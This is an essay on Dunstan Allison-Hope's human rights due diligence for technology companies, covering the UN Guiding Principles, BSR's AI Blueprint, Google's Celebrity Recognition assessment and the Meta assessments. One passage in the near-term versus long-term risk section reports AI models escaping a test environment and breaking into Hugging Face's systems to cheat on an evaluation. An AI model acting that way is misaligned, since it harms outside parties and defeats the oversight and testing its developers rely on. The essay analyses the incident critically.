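# Dunstan Allison-Hope on human rights due diligence for AI companies

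## Allison-Hope's career and his case for human rights standards in AI

Dunstan Allison-Hope is a consultant on technology and human rights. For much of his career he has assessed how the products and policies of Google, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and other companies affect people's rights. That work led him to argue that the world already has good standards for judging artificial intelligence, above all the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), and does not need a new set of ethics principles.

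Allison-Hope began in 1999 on the sustainability team of BT, the British telecommunications company. In 2004 he moved to BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit that advises companies on sustainability and human rights, where he stayed for 20 years. Between 2006 and 2008 he helped run the negotiations that created the Global Network Initiative (GNI), in which technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups agreed on common principles for privacy and free expression. It launched in October 2008, according to BSR. He then turned increasingly to human rights assessments, which study how a company, product, policy or market affects people's rights at one point in time. Allison-Hope's *25 Insights, 25 Years* (2024), a career review published as he left BSR, puts the number at more than 120. He has worked independently since then. He rejoined the GNI as an independent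 expert in April 2024, according to its *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2024). He also sits on the board of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online, according to *Dunstan Allison-Hope*, a profile by Sancroft, a consultancy he advises.

BSR consultants hired by companies such as Google or Meta can see products before launch and question the people who build them, but publication depends on the client, which limits what outsiders can check. In 2020, Allison-Hope acknowledged in BSR's *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade* that most of the assessments had stayed private. The figure of 120 probably includes a good deal of teamwork, since in March 2022 a BSR team that included him put the whole organisation's assessments for technology companies at around 100, in *Applying the UNGPs to Technology*. A large part of his case therefore rests on his own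 testimony, and he says openly that he wrote the 2024 paper from "experience alone", without research or interviews.

### How the UN Guiding Principles work

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UNGPs unanimously in 2011. They contain no new rights. The rights come from other texts, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, and the UNGPs set out who has to do what about them. They have three pillars:

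- States have a duty to protect people from human rights abuses, including abuses by companies.
- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm and dealing with any harm they are involved in.
- People whose rights a company has harmed should have access to remedy, such as compensation or the reversal of a decision.

The UNGPs give companies a responsibility rather than a legal duty, so nobody can sue a company for breaching the UNGPs themselves, though legislators have since copied parts of them into law.

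Suppose a software company (the developer) sells a program that scores recorded job interviews, and a supermarket chain (the deployer) uses the scores to reject applicants. The program was trained on recordings of people who got jobs in the past. Few of them had a speech impairment, and the program gives low scores to applicants who do. Those applicants are rightsholders, meaning people whose human rights a company's activity may affect. Their rights to work and to be free from discrimination are at stake.

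Respecting rights requires human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four stages. First, the company assesses its effects on people, here by testing the program on disabled speakers and talking to disabled jobseekers. A human rights assessment, however thorough, covers only this stage. The company then addresses what it finds, perhaps by retraining the program or offering a human interviewer. It tracks whether the fix works, for instance by comparing rejection rates every month, and it reports the results.

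A company that cannot fix everything at once starts with the harms that are most severe for the people affected, regardless of the effect on the business. Severity has three components. Scale is how grave the harm is. Losing the chance of a livelihood is serious, though less so than losing one's life. Scope is how many people suffer the harm, which in this case grows with every employer that buys the tool. Irremediability is how hard the harm is to put right. A rejected applicant may never find out what happened, or may find out only after somebody else has the job. Benefits elsewhere do not offset these harms, so the developer cannot weigh the thousands of interviews its program speeds up against the people it wrongly turns away.

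What a company then has to do depends on its connection to the harm.

| Connection | In the hiring example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The supermarket chain rejects disabled applicants because of their scores | Stop, and provide remedy |
| Contribute | The developer sold the program without testing it on disabled people | End its own contribution, press the chain to change, and help provide remedy |
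| Directly linked | A cloud company hosts the program but had no part in its design or use | Use its leverage; it may help with remedy but does not have to |

Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of another party that does harm. For example, the cloud company could threaten to end the developer's contract. The difference between contributing to a harm and merely being linked to it can involve a good deal of money, because companies that contribute owe remedy. BSR wrote in a 2020 post that technology companies seldom cause harm outright, since their customers and users decide what happens with the product. Whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it is often arguable, and Allison-Hope concedes that reasonable people will disagree when customers use a product in ways its maker never intended.

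### The 2018 Blueprint

Allison-Hope was applying these ideas to AI well before chatbots made it widely discussed. In *Remedy against the Machine*, Allison-Hope (2017) examined how people can get remedy when a machine has made the decision. On 28 August 2018, he published *Artificial Intelligence: A Rights-Based Blueprint for Business*, a set of three short papers, through BSR (Allison-Hope, 2018). Paper 1 gives the reasons for a rights-based approach, Paper 2 extends it to companies outside the technology industry, and Paper 3 covers due diligence in practice.

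Companies and research groups were rapidly producing AI ethics principles, including Google, which issued its own that year. In the launch post, BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Allison-Hope credited them with a "tremendously positive contribution" and proposed three enhancements. Human rights should be an essential part of business policy on AI. Companies outside the technology industry should get more involved. Developers and users of AI should adopt the due diligence methods of the business and human rights field, although he expected those methods to need "significant stretching and innovation". BSR called the papers working papers and asked for comments.

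In *Paper 1* (2018), the theoretical part, Allison-Hope and Mark Hodge state their position as ten beliefs grounded in the UNGPs. One is that everyone along the AI value chain has responsibilities, including companies in other industries that buy AI. Another is that responsible conduct concerns the business models and strategies companies use to bring AI to market, as well as the technology itself. They also hold that people whose rights an AI system has violated should have access to remedy.

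The Blueprint's beliefs assign obligations to particular parties, so the rejected applicant in the hiring example has somebody to complain to. A typical ethics principle, such as "AI should be fair", describes a property that a system ought to have, but doesn't specify who must act if the system lacks it or what the person affected can demand.

### Why human rights and not new ethics principles

By 2024 Allison-Hope was blunter, writing that international human rights instruments had served as a checklist for new technologies, "far outperforming newly created ethics-based approaches and frameworks". He gave three main reasons.

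Completeness matters most to Allison-Hope. An assessor who works through the full list of human rights has to consider even those nobody had thought of, and Allison-Hope says this has turned up surprises "countless times". A team that starts from its own list of fairness, privacy and transparency would probably catch the hiring tool's bias against disabled speakers, but it might well not ask whether the tool also marks down people who mention a trade union, which is a question about freedom of association.

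A human rights approach also focuses on the people at greatest risk of becoming vulnerable or marginalised, whereas product teams tend to think about the typical user or the early adopter. A tool's average accuracy can look excellent even if it fails nearly everyone with a stammer.

Rights can conflict, and human rights law has established tests for such cases. For example, scanning all private messages for images of child abuse could help protect children but would reduce everybody's privacy. Under these tests, a messaging company considering the measure would have to assess whether a clear and public rule allows it (legality), whether its aim is proper (legitimacy), whether something less intrusive would achieve the aim (necessity), and whether the loss of privacy is out of proportion to the gain (proportionality). Allison-Hope reports that his team found such principles very practical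 when it assessed Meta's plans for end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message.

Some AI researchers have reached a similar position. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) observe that work on AI ethics often assumes a consensus about values, which is doubtful in a pluralistic world, and they propose universal human rights as the shared base. Chatham House, the London policy institute, leaves more room for ethics, as long as it complements human rights law and does not compete with it. Allison-Hope held a similar view in 2018. His stronger claim of 2024 would need support from a comparison, such as one between two teams assessing the same product, one with an ethics framework and the other with the human rights catalogue, but he does not cite any.

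The case for human rights standards in AI faces two serious objections. One is that the standards are too general to help an engineer. A right to non-discrimination does not specify how large a gap in rejection rates between disabled and other applicants is tolerable, or how to measure it. The other is that governments wrote human rights treaties to bind governments. A state that restricts a right usually does so by law, and courts can review the restriction, whereas a company that applies the necessity and proportionality tests to its own product is judging its own conduct.

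Lane (2022), a legal scholar, finds in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that the human rights framework for AI is far from fully developed, particularly on what private businesses must do and how anyone can hold them to account. Yuval Shany, also a legal scholar, writes in a white paper for Oxford University's AI ethics institute that hopes of making technology companies answer for violations "remain largely unmet".

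### *Ten Insights* and the reply to the objections

Allison-Hope gave his fullest reply in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, a paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) grant that the human rights instruments address governments, but argue that the UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises (recommendations from governments to companies) already translate those instruments into instructions for business, while states keep the ultimate duty to protect.

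His argument works for the content of the standards, since a company cannot plausibly claim to have no idea what respect for human rights would involve. It is much weaker on enforcement, because the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are not binding by themselves, and a company that ignores them may face nothing worse than criticism. Allison-Hope has long wanted regulation alongside voluntary action, and his argument seems to need it.

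Allison-Hope and colleagues make two points about the generality of human rights standards. First, UN committees, courts and independent experts have spent decades working out what each right means in practice, so companies have more than the text itself to guide them. Second, they argue that law and policy should set broad outcomes and processes, such as risk assessment and transparency, while industry standards, which can change quickly, should deal with specific technical problems. Their example is the technical standard for certifying where a picture or video came from. They also think broad rules stay relevant longer. EU legislators drafted the AI Act before the prominent developments in generative AI, with the concerns of that time in mind, including emotion recognition.

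Allison-Hope had already conceded part of the objection in 2024. He wrote that human rights define "how" a company should do business but do not always settle "what" business it should do. People broadly agree on the human rights risks of releasing a generative AI model openly, which gives bad actors access to it, and of keeping it closed, which means fewer outsiders can spot its flaws, but they disagree on which is better. He says the same of decisions to leave a country or to sell to the police or the military. The concession is significant because these are some of the biggest choices an AI company makes.

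*Ten Insights* is more specific than the Blueprint about where AI rules go wrong. Allison-Hope and his colleagues praise the OECD's AI Principles, which have referred directly to OECD standards of business conduct since a revision in May 2024. They criticize the EU AI Act and the 2023 risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, for citing neither the UNGPs nor the OECD Guidelines, because companies may then end up with a different method for every jurisdiction.

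The paper also expresses less confidence in the one-off assessment, the product on which Allison-Hope built his career. The technology changes while an assessment is under way, yet readers treat the findings as permanently true. He made the same complaint in 2024, adding that companies sometimes diligently review their progress on recommendations that no longer fit. The paper instead proposes a register of risks to people that a company updates regularly, along with cybersecurity practices such as live threat intelligence and incident response. It also calls for a review process that permits "getting to no", where a company drops a product or rethinks it from the bottom up, but gives no example of a company that did so.

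Allison-Hope's four co-authors all worked at Google at the time (one has since left), and Google funded his part. The ten insights passed what the authors call a repetition test, meaning that experienced practitioners kept giving the same advice. That is decent evidence that practitioners believe the advice, but no evidence that it works. Several recommendations would also suit a large technology company, for example that detailed requirements often belong in voluntary standards, and that regulators should give companies credit for conversations with outside groups that they already hold for their own purposes. But Allison-Hope already preferred short, general rules before Google funded him. In *25 Insights*, he complained about the 1,700 pages of guidance that the regulator Ofcom issued to go with Britain's Online Safety Act.

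In the 2024 paper, Allison-Hope also proposes adding a fourth pillar to the UNGPs, "the shared opportunity to promote" human rights, to cover the good that companies can do as well as the harm they should avoid. He reasons that business leaders respond to opportunities and that few have time to study the UNGPs closely. He sees the danger that companies will use good works to hide harms, and insists that benefits must never offset harms. The proposal fits a little awkwardly with his view that existing standards work very well for modern technology, and he expects people attached to those standards to object.

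### Near-term and long-term risk

The rise of generative AI set off an argument over which dangers deserve attention. Some people worry about future systems that escape human control and might destroy or enslave humanity, while others worry about bias, surveillance and discrimination in systems that employers, courts and social media companies already use. In 2024 Allison-Hope sided firmly with those focused on near-term harms. Many human rights groups have taken the same side. Global Partners Digital's *What would a human rights-based approach to AI governance look like?* (2023), for example, emphasizes people's rights "in the here and now".

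He did borrow scenario planning from the other side. The assessor imagines several plausible futures, asks who would be harmed in each, and prepares responses for all of them. This helps because an assessor often has to judge a product before anyone knows who will use it or for what. Allison-Hope and his colleague Hannah Darnton had already described a workshop that combined the technique with human rights due diligence, in BSR's *Four Reflections on the Human Rights Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2018). To their knowledge, nobody had tried the combination since the UNGPs appeared. Allison-Hope also argued that work on present harms prepares society for later ones, because it tests safeguards and improves regulation.

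Events in 2026 make the division between the schools hard to maintain. That summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. This was an actual case of loss of control, which had been the long-term school's subject. The models did not need to be conscious to do it, but in a 2024 footnote Allison-Hope had defined artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical agent with "self-awareness, consciousness" as well as human abilities, which made the topic look remote.

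His way of asking questions holds up better. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, read the incident in human rights terms and object to the headlines about rogue agents. They argue that such talk places the risk inside the model and draws attention away from the people who set up the test and from anyone who might be owed an explanation. An independent investigation described several human design decisions that contributed to the breach, and OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment on the internet in May. In UNGP terms, that looks like a failure to track, or to act on what the tracking found. OpenAI was also running the test itself, with no customer in between, so it is much closer to having caused the harm than a developer usually is.

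The severity test works less well here. It ranks harms by what they do to people, so a break-in at one company would probably rank below a hiring tool that shuts thousands of disabled people out of work, because the break-in may have hurt few people and engineers can repair the damage. That seems right as a judgement about the harm done, but the same behaviour in a hospital's network could kill people. Scenario planning, the technique he took from the long-term school, would identify that risk. His claim that near-term work prepares for long-term risk is also only partly supported. Incident response and public reporting apply to both kinds of problem, but years spent removing bias from hiring software would not have taught anyone how to keep an agent inside its test environment.

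## The 2019 assessment of Google's Celebrity Recognition tool

On 30 October 2019 Google launched Celebrity Recognition, a tool that finds famous actors and athletes in photos and video. BSR had assessed the tool's human rights risks during development. The public record of the assessment is a four-page summary, BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019). Publishing even a summary is unusual. According to BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), consultants had carried out many such assessments of AI by February 2025, but nobody had published one in full.

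The summary doesn't name individual authors. Allison-Hope announced the results with two BSR colleagues, and in 2024 he listed face recognition among the products he had assessed, so he very probably worked on this assessment.

### The method

In *Paper 3*, the practical part of the 2018 Blueprint, Allison-Hope and Hodge (2018) propose that due diligence on AI cover a wide range of human rights during product design, as some companies already did with privacy. Companies should know their customers, since responsibility differs along the value chain. They should also test products against uncertain futures, look for ways in which AI could advance people's rights, and work with other companies and governments on shared problems.

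BSR's 2025 guide, published after Allison-Hope left, describes how to carry out an assessment. Assessors first define what they are assessing, such as a model, one use of it, or a single sale. They get the cooperation of the teams that will have to act on the findings, study the product, and interview staff, outside experts and, where possible, people it may affect. Then they go through the internationally recognised human rights one by one and write down how the product could affect each. The guide's summary list has 29 entries, from the right to life to internet access. Findings need to be more specific than "privacy risk", and BSR gives the example that a model's output may leak users' data from the training set.

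Next, the assessors rate each possible harm for severity and likelihood, often on a scale from very small to large. BSR calls the combination salience, and the most salient harms take priority. Some assessors put numbers in a spreadsheet, but BSR warns that numbers should not constrain professional judgement and describes the exercise as "more of an art than a science". Two competent teams could presumably rank the same risks differently. Assessors also have to watch for harms that build up, such as the damage that millions of sexist pictures from an image generator may do, even though a single picture does little.

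Finally, the assessors establish how the company is connected to each harm and how much leverage it has, and recommend action to match.

### What Google planned to sell

Studios and broadcasters own huge archives that are hard to search without paying people to label the footage. Celebrity Recognition compared the faces in a customer's video with a database of licensed photographs and identified who appeared in each frame or scene. The product managers Barnes and Schwartz (2019) wrote in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* that the database covered thousands of people around the world.

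In 2018 a council of senior Google executives backed a proposal from Google Cloud, the company's business computing arm, not to offer general-purpose face recognition before working through important technical and policy questions. Such a tool would let a customer upload a photograph of anybody and search for that person. The council advised the team to look for narrow products instead, and later approved the Celebrity Recognition tool, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*.

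### The rights at risk

Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee (2019) write in *Google's Human Rights by Design* that the tool might affect rights including privacy, freedom of expression, security, children's rights, non-discrimination and access to culture.

The privacy problem is mostly about consent. An actor who agreed to be photographed did not necessarily agree to be recognised by software, and the record of what they did agree to may be split among several companies. The tool also raises concerns about children's rights because there is no agreed definition of a celebrity, and a loose one could include a film star's ten-year-old child.

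On freedom of expression, BSR expected governments to take an interest once they learned that broadcasters could find particular people in their footage. Officials might demand that a company blur or remove politically active performers, or hand over data about where someone had been. On non-discrimination, BSR noted that such tools may identify people of some races more accurately than others. Customers might also reinforce stereotypes by combining face recognition with software that labels actions or emotions.

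BSR also treated celebrities as potentially vulnerable, which a product team might well have missed. Celebrities face harassment on a scale that few private individuals do, especially if they are also, for example, gay or from an ethnic minority. Labelled footage makes it easier to produce fake or inflammatory videos of them.

### From risk to safeguard

BSR's main recommendations, and the rules that Google applied at launch, were as follows.

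| Concern | BSR's recommendation | Google's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Children or private people end up in the database | Include only people who deliberately sought a public role | Actors and athletes who make their main living by voluntarily appearing on TV or in films |
| The tool recognises people against their will | Let celebrities opt out | A request form for removal |
| Customers use it on riskier material, such as security camera footage | Limit the permitted content in the terms of service | Professionally produced video only |
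| The wrong customers buy it | Vet customers before selling | Manual review, open only to established media and entertainment companies and their partners |

Google's final definition of a celebrity was narrower than the one in BSR's summary, which covered anyone whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention. BSR's definition could include politicians, whom a hostile government might particularly want to find. The opt-out is a weaker safeguard because it leaves people in the database until they hear about the tool and ask to be removed. BSR stressed informed consent, which people give in advance.

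Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* reported that the assessment had highlighted the danger of customers repurposing the tool for surveillance. BSR did not publish its ratings, but the reasoning is easy enough to reconstruct. Suppose a state broadcaster runs the tool over footage of a demonstration and passes the names to the police. That affects privacy and freedom of assembly, and potentially liberty. The scale is grave because people may go to prison, and they cannot get that time back. The scope depends on whose faces are in the database, which could include anyone in the country if customers can add to it.

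The broadcaster and the police would cause the harm. Google would be linked to it, and would arguably contribute if it had sold the tool without any checks. Google has the most leverage before the sale, because afterwards it sees little of what customers do, so the safeguards have to work early. Google vetted buyers, restricted the footage they could use, and barred them from adding anyone to the list, even for private use. The ban on additions is probably the strongest safeguard, because it prevents the tool from identifying ordinary demonstrators and does not depend on a customer keeping a promise. It is not among the recommendations in BSR's summary, so it may have come from Google's own reviews.

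Some risk remains, because an actor who joined the demonstration would still be on the list and the broadcaster might pass the vetting. News footage is professionally filmed, so the content rule seems to allow it, although BSR considered news riskier than mainstream film. The broadcaster could then find and delete every appearance by that actor. Only Google's terms of use would prohibit this, and Google would struggle to notice a breach. To compensate, BSR recommended regular feedback sessions and training for customers. The summary records what Google intended to do about most of BSR's other recommendations, but not about these two.

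BSR did not review the tool's accuracy, which Google handled separately. Google reported "extensive fairness testing" but gave no results. That is a serious gap, because Google acknowledged in the same report that face recognition systems often do worse for women and people of colour. In a film archive, the tool might leave Black actors out of search results or credit them with someone else's scenes. Outsiders can judge the safeguards against misuse from the published material, but not whether the tool treated people equally.

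Google no longer offers the tool. Google Cloud deprecated the image version on 16 September 2024 and set its shutdown for 16 September 2025. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* lists the same dates for the video version. Neither deprecation notice gives a reason. Google's 2020 account of the case does not include how many customers the company turned away or how many celebrities opted out, so there is little evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

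### How to do business, and whether to

BSR's summary contains no recommendation on whether Google should launch the tool. Google wrote in a later post, *Respecting rights*, that it had commissioned the assessment before creating the product, while BSR places the assessment during development. Either way, Google's executives had already decided on narrow face recognition products in 2018.

In 2019 a Google Cloud review committee decided against a product for judging people's creditworthiness because it might produce worse outcomes for women and marginalised groups. Google cited its AI principle against unfair bias. This is slightly awkward for Allison-Hope, because a company's ethics principle led to a firm refusal, while the published human rights assessment contained no such refusal.

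Allison-Hope conceded this limit in 2024, when he said that human rights determine "how" a company should do business but not always "what" business it should do. In his example of open and closed AI models, an assessor can rate the severity of both the fraud that open release makes easier and the data leaks that may go unnoticed in a closed model. If both harms are severe and fall on different people, the ratings don't determine whether the model should be open or closed. He concludes that other factors must be considered but does not specify them.

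He sees the same difficulty in sales to the police or the military. A police force might use face recognition both to find a missing child and to follow a dissident. Human rights analysis can at least supply conditions. He notes that the answer is often "we will pursue this scenario, but only under these conditions", which describes the Google case well.

Allison-Hope may concede too much when he says that human rights do not *always* settle the question. Human rights law does rule out some products. A system that let police identify everyone at a peaceful march by their face, for example, would struggle to pass the proportionality test under any conditions. His claim allows for such cases, but a company would benefit from knowing which products are ruled out.

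### Does approval with conditions legitimise face recognition?

Google launched the tool amid calls for a global moratorium on face recognition. *AI for good can cause human rights harms without appropriate safeguards*, a November 2019 commentary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, mentions these calls, prompted by findings of bias against people of colour. A supporter of a moratorium could object to BSR's work even if Celebrity Recognition never harmed anyone, because a careful assessment makes both face recognition and the company selling it look more respectable.

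This point has some merit. Google cited BSR's involvement in its launch post. On the same day, before the tool had any public track record, Allison-Hope and colleagues called the process "best practice" and encouraged other companies to copy it. The UN's B-Tech project, which applies the UNGPs to technology, has since used the assessment as an example of companies putting the principles into practice, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance of artificial intelligence*. BSR itself had warned that further risks could arise as celebrity recognition became normal in the media industry.

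The best reply is that other companies were already selling similar tools. BSR pointed out in 2019 that if Google had refused to sell its tool, customers could have gone to a provider with fewer controls. By 2024 Allison-Hope sounded more troubled by this. He asked what he had achieved if he talked a large company out of a sale and a small one supplied the same product with less scrutiny. He proposes looking beyond the single company, to industry standards, regulation and due diligence by customers.

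That is a good argument for regulation, but a weaker one for launching the product. A buyer who fails Google's vetting can still go to a competitor, so Google's conditions protect people only from Google's own customers. However, there is little sign that the narrow product led Google towards a broad one. In 2021 the company still listed its refusal to release general-purpose face recognition among its "tough decisions", and it later withdrew the celebrity tool as well. The effect on other companies is much harder to know. BSR could have reduced the risk of lending them respectability by stating which uses of face recognition it would have told Google to abandon, whatever the safeguards.

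## The assessments of Facebook in Myanmar and Meta in Israel and Palestine

Facebook hired BSR in 2018 to assess the platform's effects in Myanmar, after years of complaints that people there were using it to incite violence. Google, by contrast, sought BSR's advice on Celebrity Recognition before launch.

Allison-Hope already knew Myanmar, having carried out due diligence in 2012 and 2013 for Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, before it entered the country. He lists the assessments of Facebook in Myanmar and of Meta (the company's name since 2021) in Israel and Palestine among his work. Neither report names individual authors, so the findings are BSR's and not his alone.

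### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2009, fewer than 1% of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or home internet. By 2018, the country had about 20 million internet users and just as many Facebook users, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Most phones came with Facebook installed, and shop owners often set up accounts for their customers. Many of these new users had little practice telling news from rumour.

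In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. *Human rights due diligence within the tech sector* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that more than 10,000 people died and 730,000 fled. UN investigators called in 2018 for the military to be prosecuted for genocide, and documented how officials and Buddhist monks had used Facebook to portray the Rohingya as a threat to the nation. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) gives the example of government posts that showed photographs of dead children and falsely blamed the Rohingya.

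BSR worked on the Myanmar assessment from May to September 2018, and Facebook published it on 5 November. Facebook paid for the work, while BSR kept editorial control. BSR staff visited Myanmar twice, once to join dialogues that Facebook had arranged and once independently. They consulted about 60 people, including human rights defenders, digital rights activists, start-ups and government representatives, and interviewed Facebook employees.

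In its report, BSR described Facebook as "a useful platform for those seeking to incite violence". It wrote that nobody fully understood how posts related to offline violence, though there was evidence of a link. Harassment was also driving activists, women and minorities to censor themselves, so hate speech was reducing free expression as well as safety. Most of the people BSR consulted, including one who said "I'm dealing with scenarios where lives are at risk", worried more about dangerous posts that stayed up than about harmless ones that Facebook took down.

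The assessments mostly found Facebook's rules adequate and its enforcement poor. In August 2018 the company had about 60 Burmese-language reviewers, or one for every 330,000 users. Interviewees wanted reviewers to see whole comment threads. They also pointed out that people in Myanmar tend to copy and paste a post instead of sharing it, so removing the original can leave many copies up.

BSR recommended a dedicated team with local knowledge, a lower threshold for removing misinformation that could lead to violence, enforcement data specific to Myanmar, a plan for the 2020 election and a company-wide human rights policy. It asked Facebook to explore ways of keeping removed posts as evidence. It also suggested regular public briefings modelled on Telenor's, which several interviewees had praised.

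Facebook agreed that it "can and should do more". The company's reply, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), reported that Facebook now had 99 reviewers. In the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech and found 63% of them before any user complained, up from 13% in late 2017. That is real progress, but the percentage covers only the posts Facebook acted on, so it doesn't show how much hate speech stayed online. In August 2020 the company began giving UN investigators data it had preserved in 2018. It did not adopt the human rights policy until March 2021, eight years after it learned of the hatred on its platform in Myanmar, according to Hakim's *Do Not Trust Facebook to Enforce Human Rights*.

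### Linked to the violence, or contributing to it

BSR classed Facebook as directly linked to incitement in Myanmar. On this view, users caused the harm by breaking Facebook's rules, while Facebook neither caused nor contributed to it and so did not owe the victims remedy. BSR advised the company to help make people aware of ways to seek justice, but said explicitly that it was not recommending that Facebook provide remedy itself.

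John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who wrote the UNGPs, reached the opposite conclusion ten days later. In *Facebook in the Rest of the World*, Ruggie (2018) accepts that a platform may get even a very serious case wrong once or twice. But he argues that when a company persistently refuses to make substantial changes, the finding that it contributed becomes "inescapable".

BSR's own report supports Ruggie, since it records that local organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. BSR could reply that it was rating risks over the next five years, and that by late 2018 Facebook was hiring reviewers and had banned the army's commander-in-chief. A company that is fixing a problem may well be only linked to the next incident. But this leaves Facebook's connection to the violence of 2017 unclassified, and the victims of that violence have the strongest claim to remedy.

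The report also assigns responsibility unevenly. BSR held that Facebook contributes to a violation of free expression when it removes a legitimate post by mistake, but is only linked to the harm when it leaves up a call to violence. By 2022 BSR had changed its approach somewhat. Its Israel and Palestine report cited the UNGPs in counting Meta's failures to act as actions.

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts by algorithm for each user. If the ranking put calls to violence in front of more people, Facebook's own design helped cause the harm, and "directly linked" would be very hard to defend. BSR mentions the ranking in its description of the product and recommends research into how hate speech spreads, but it does not examine whether the algorithm made matters worse. Latonero and Agarwal conclude that the assessment missed the most salient impacts, and argue that an assessment of AI has to cover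 the technology's performance and the business model behind it. Allison-Hope and Hodge had made a similar point about business models in the Blueprint, published in August 2018 while BSR was still working on Myanmar. Facebook clearly knew that it controlled how widely posts spread, since it announced in its reply to BSR that it would limit the distribution of violent and dehumanising comments while reviewers checked them.

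Other critics objected to the focus on the future. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), from an international law blog, notes that the UNGPs tell companies to "identify and assess" their impacts, whereas BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" them, and so arguably avoided judging the harm already done. The post also wrongly says that BSR ignored the "directly linked" category. Allison-Hope had defended the focus on the future on the day of publication, in BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018). He wrote that the UN and others had documented the past, and that BSR did not want to "reproduce what was already known".

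It is a reasonable point about the atrocities themselves, which a small team of consultants could not have investigated as thoroughly as the UN, but a poor one about Facebook's part in them. According to Opinio Juris, the UN investigators had asked Facebook for country-level data on hate speech and not received it. BSR could interview Facebook's employees and read its documents, so it was much better placed to find out what the company had known and what its software had done.

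### Moderation in Arabic and Hebrew

The second assessment did look back, at events that began in May 2021. Protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a conflict in which Hamas, the group governing Gaza, fired rockets at Israel, and Israel bombed Gaza. Civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian posts and that antisemitic content was increasing. That September the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Allison-Hope had contributed to the Board's creation through an earlier assessment. BSR finished its work in April 2022, and *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) announced the results on 22 September.

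BSR found that, in both Arabic and Hebrew, Meta removed posts that broke no rule (over-enforcement) and left up posts that did (under-enforcement). But over-enforcement was greater in Arabic and under-enforcement in Hebrew. This was partly because Meta had a classifier, an algorithm that picks out posts likely to break the rules, for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so it automatically flagged Arabic posts at a much higher rate.

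The Arabic classifiers were probably also less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and Meta had trained the classifiers on decisions by human reviewers, some of whom lacked the necessary knowledge of language and culture. The classifiers would have reproduced their mistakes. When a classifier flagged a post, Meta may have sent it to a reviewer who spoke a different dialect. A reviewer from Morocco, say, could mistake a Palestinian expression of grief for praise of an armed group.

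When Meta wrongly removed content, the user also received a strike. Strikes could make an account harder to find or push its posts down other people's feeds, and Meta lifted a mistaken strike only if the user appealed successfully. A journalist could therefore lose much of their audience in the middle of a war.

Meta's problem in Hebrew was largely a lack of capacity. It had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Its caseload then rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and it had too few reviewers in both Arabic and Hebrew.

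BSR distinguishes intentional bias, where a company deliberately treats some people differently, from unintentional bias, where a rule looks neutral or exists for legal reasons but affects some people differently. It found several instances of unintentional bias and no evidence of intentional bias. For example, Meta banned praise of organisations on a list that drew on US terrorism designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. The list included Hamas, and Meta made no exception for comments on how Hamas governed. A Gaza resident who praised the local authorities could therefore break the rule, while an Israeli who praised theirs would not. The penalties for breaking it were especially severe. In another case, a contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the "Al Aqsa Brigade" and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using to discuss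 the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

Rights groups welcomed the findings. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, said that "now we have the receipts" to prove bias. But a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022) called Meta's censorship of Palestinians "deliberate", which BSR had not found. BSR based its conclusion on interviews and on data that Meta supplied, and a company is least likely to hand over evidence of its own bad intent. The person whose post disappeared suffers the same loss whether or not Meta intended it, and BSR held that Meta had to address it.

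The size of the difference between the languages is harder to establish. BSR adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules. If more Arabic posts came close to breaking them, Meta would have made more mistakes in Arabic even with equally good moderation. BSR acknowledged that this data was missing and published no error rates, so its explanation of the causes is more persuasive than any ranking of the two languages would be.

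### What Meta did with the recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations. In September 2022 Meta promised to carry out ten in full and four in part, said it would study whether another six were feasible, and declined one. According to Lawfare, a US legal publication, the declined recommendation was to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media; Meta preferred to rely on its own lawyers.

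In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 recommendations as implemented by June 2025, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. The total slightly overstates Meta's progress, because Meta counts partial implementation as "complete". The 16 also include four things Meta had already done by September 2022, which it had left out of its earlier counts of implemented recommendations.

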